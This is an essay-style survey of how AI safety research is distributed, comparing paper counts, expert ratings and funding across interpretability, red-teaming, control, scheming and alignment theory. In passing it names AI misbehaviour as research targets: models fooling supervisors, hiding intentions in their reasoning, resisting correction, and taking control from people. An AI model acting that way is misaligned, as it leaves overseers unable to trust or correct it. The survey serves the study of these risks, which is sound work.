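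Some questions fall between AI safety and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro describe studies finding that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. Safety researchers use these techniques, yet the studies appeared as ethics research. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because Silva and Oduro's definitions assign most research on social bias to ethics. But when they checked the wording of 254 papers about race, regardless of category, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

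### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with papers from six American universities. It classed 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as research on safety or reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while research on bias came mainly from the universities.

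A keyword search of all the papers' titles and abstracts covered eight subjects that matter once people are using a system, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. These subjects accounted for only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The search probably missed many papers, since it relied on particular words and found only five papers on copyright.

Strauss and colleagues blame limited access to data and companies' incentives. Companies have records of how people use their systems, but outside researchers rarely see them. Companies also may not want to publish results that could hurt sales or help someone sue them.

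The detailed figures support this only in part. Relative to their total output, universities published two to three times as much as companies on medicine and misinformation. Companies published twice as much on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors that customers are likely to notice. But the two groups published at nearly the same rate on persuasion, flattery and related behavior, which could also embarrass a company. There were only about six company papers and 16 university papers on those subjects.

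### Work outside the conferences

Many AI safety researchers publish on blogs and forums, which conference counts leave out. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a project of Arb Research, covers papers and posts from the year to November 2025. It lists about 770 outputs under particular agendas, some more than once. The table compares their distribution with that of the conference papers, although the categories match only roughly.

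| Direction | Conference papers, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) | Papers and posts, 2024–2025 (Arb Research) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 34.9% | 26% |
| Red-teaming | 19.3% | 7% |
| Alignment theory, including agent foundations | 1.7% | 8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0.9% | 3% |
| Deception and scheming | 0.6% | 4% |
| Control | 0.1% | 3% |

Control and alignment theory are therefore less neglected than the conference papers suggest, but interpretability is the largest direction in both columns. Sparse autoencoders and related methods alone had 44 outputs, more than any other entry except red-teaming, even though Google DeepMind's team had made them a lower priority in March 2025.

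Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and admits that it mostly found "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. Counting papers can also greatly underestimate how much work goes into a direction. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, improve models by repeatedly adjusting their behavior, yet its review lists only 18 outputs on doing this during training.

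The review also estimates that the field is growing by around 20 percent a year, while safety papers at the conferences more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The two figures measure different things, but machine learning researchers may have taken up safety topics, or described existing work in safety terms, without joining the community that Arb Research follows.

### What experts consider promising

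A low paper count shows neglect only if the topic deserves more work. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate 105 research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's promise score was its two average ratings multiplied together, with a maximum of 25.

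| Area | Rank | Promise | Conference papers in the closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 20.22 | 12 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and related abilities | 3 | 20.19 | 14 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 8 | 18.29 | 19 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 17.50 | 761 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 17.00 | 2 |

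Tests for dangerous capabilities look neglected at the conferences when judged by this survey, but companies, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR also do this work and may publish it as reports or keep it private. The experts also saw value in interpretability, since two areas of it made the top 15. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) similarly reports that interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and tests that examine only a model's behavior. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, an account of the same interviews, notes that the interviewees were not a representative sample.

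The exact ranking of the 105 areas means little. Only 53 of the 515 invited experts took part, and most rated just a few areas. The top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third. Many of the invited experts had written leading papers in the listed areas, so they may have favored their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the survey was anonymous.

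The survey is even less useful for judging theory. The theoretical areas ranked near the bottom included research on why very large networks learn as well as they do, which is quite different from agent foundations. The survey's question about what $10 million would achieve in two years also puts slow research at a disadvantage.

### Why papers cluster

Papers may cluster because researchers follow each other towards work that is easy to measure and publish. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without a ranking of approaches, newcomers and funders may crowd into the prevailing ones and overlook better ones. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1 percent studied people. Researchers can calculate how often an attack on a chatbot succeeds, but they have no agreed way to measure whether today's control methods would work on a much more capable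 system.

A field can narrow without herding if its researchers prefer measurable problems, much as people in the gem experiment stopped exploring once they knew where to find a ruby.

Researchers may instead have converged on the same problems for good reason, because new models made those problems possible to study. Red-teaming and alignment training grew as companies released chatbots, which gave researchers something to attack and improve. Researchers also quickly took up emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave generally. Arb Research called it a new agenda and listed 17 outputs in the review year.

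Tractability doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the crowded areas don't have the highest tractability ratings. Experts gave 4.00 to checking and applying interpretability methods and 3.50 to understanding how language models reason, but 4.25 to both control and tests for deception, and 4.33 to tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These differences are small and come from few raters, but they don't explain why interpretability has hundreds more papers.

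Access to resources might explain why some directions get more papers than others. A project that is feasible with $10 million can be impossible for a doctoral student. A student can study the internals of a small public model on a modest budget, but testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires specialists, and the results may be too dangerous to publish.

Lack of access cannot fully explain why so few papers study AI systems in use, though. Strauss and colleagues found that companies published less on the subject than universities did, despite having the data, so incentives probably matter too. If companies opened their usage records to outsiders, a sharp rise in university research on deployed systems would show how much lack of access had limited it.

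The publication data also count against the simplest form of herding, in which everyone moves to the early favorite. Interpretability was the favorite in 2020, and its share has fallen since. But none of these studies recorded why researchers chose their topics, so they don't show how much of the clustering is herding. Conferences could help by asking researchers, when they submit a paper, which safety direction they consider most valuable and why they work on the one they do. If most people submitting interpretability papers named a different direction, they would be choosing their topic for some reason other than their own view of what matters most, such as their colleagues' influence or the job market.

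### Neglected for which goal?

Researchers who disagree about the purpose of alignment will also disagree about what is neglected. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three goals that people call "alignment": making AI systems do what their developers want, keeping the use of AI from creating or worsening social problems, and preventing advanced systems from pursuing harmful goals and taking control from people.

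Progress towards one goal can set back another. Getting a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable. Training a model to write out only inoffensive reasoning may please users while teaching it to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves several goals, but doubt the goals are generally compatible.

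They show that conflicts are possible, but not how common or serious those conflicts are. They suggest measuring whether interventions that reduce invented facts also strengthen the abilities a model would need for scheming. Even if such conflicts are rare, the three goals still compete for researchers' time.

The field looks well staffed to someone who mainly wants AI products to work as intended, since companies have hundreds of people adjusting models. Someone who fears a takeover may see far too little work on control. Someone concerned with social harm may notice that only 11 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10 percent for inequality and unemployment as well as for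 weapons and cyberattacks, even if governments and organizations made practical efforts to reduce the risks.

Work on preventing a takeover is uneven too. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, matches research agendas to 13 problems that one school of thought considers central. Twenty-nine agendas address the risk that an AI system's goals will lead it astray in unfamiliar situations, and 26 address the risk that it will fool its supervisors. Only six address the difficulty of building a system that accepts correction. None addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent disaster would be too complicated for people to check. These numbers are crude, since an agenda with one researcher counts as much as one with a hundred, and a problem may have no agenda because nobody knows how to begin.

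### Paying for neglected directions

Control is the most promising example of a small direction that grew with outside funding. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed it with grants from several philanthropies, including Open Philanthropy. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have since endorsed it, and Arb Research listed 22 outputs on it in one year. The grants paid for the early work, but the idea's appeal, or the arrival of AI agents that companies needed to supervise, may have contributed as much to the later growth.

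Searching for neglected ideas in general has produced less so far. AE Studio and others look for good, overlooked alignment ideas and build prototypes to test them. The review listed three outputs from this effort, though the search could be worthwhile if even one idea succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund alignment research by outsiders, including people from fields such as complexity theory and game theory. Arb Research's review provides a baseline for judging the project, since it found only four outputs in the year to November 2025 that used such fields to prove that a safety method would work given enough resources. If that number grows much faster than output in comparable areas of theory that the project doesn't fund, the grants probably helped. The evidence would be stronger if the new papers came from people who had previously worked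 on something else.

Small grants may do little for some directions. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated controlling access to AI systems 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and several other kinds of security showed a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programs lasting two to five years for this work because it needs expensive infrastructure and people from several disciplines.
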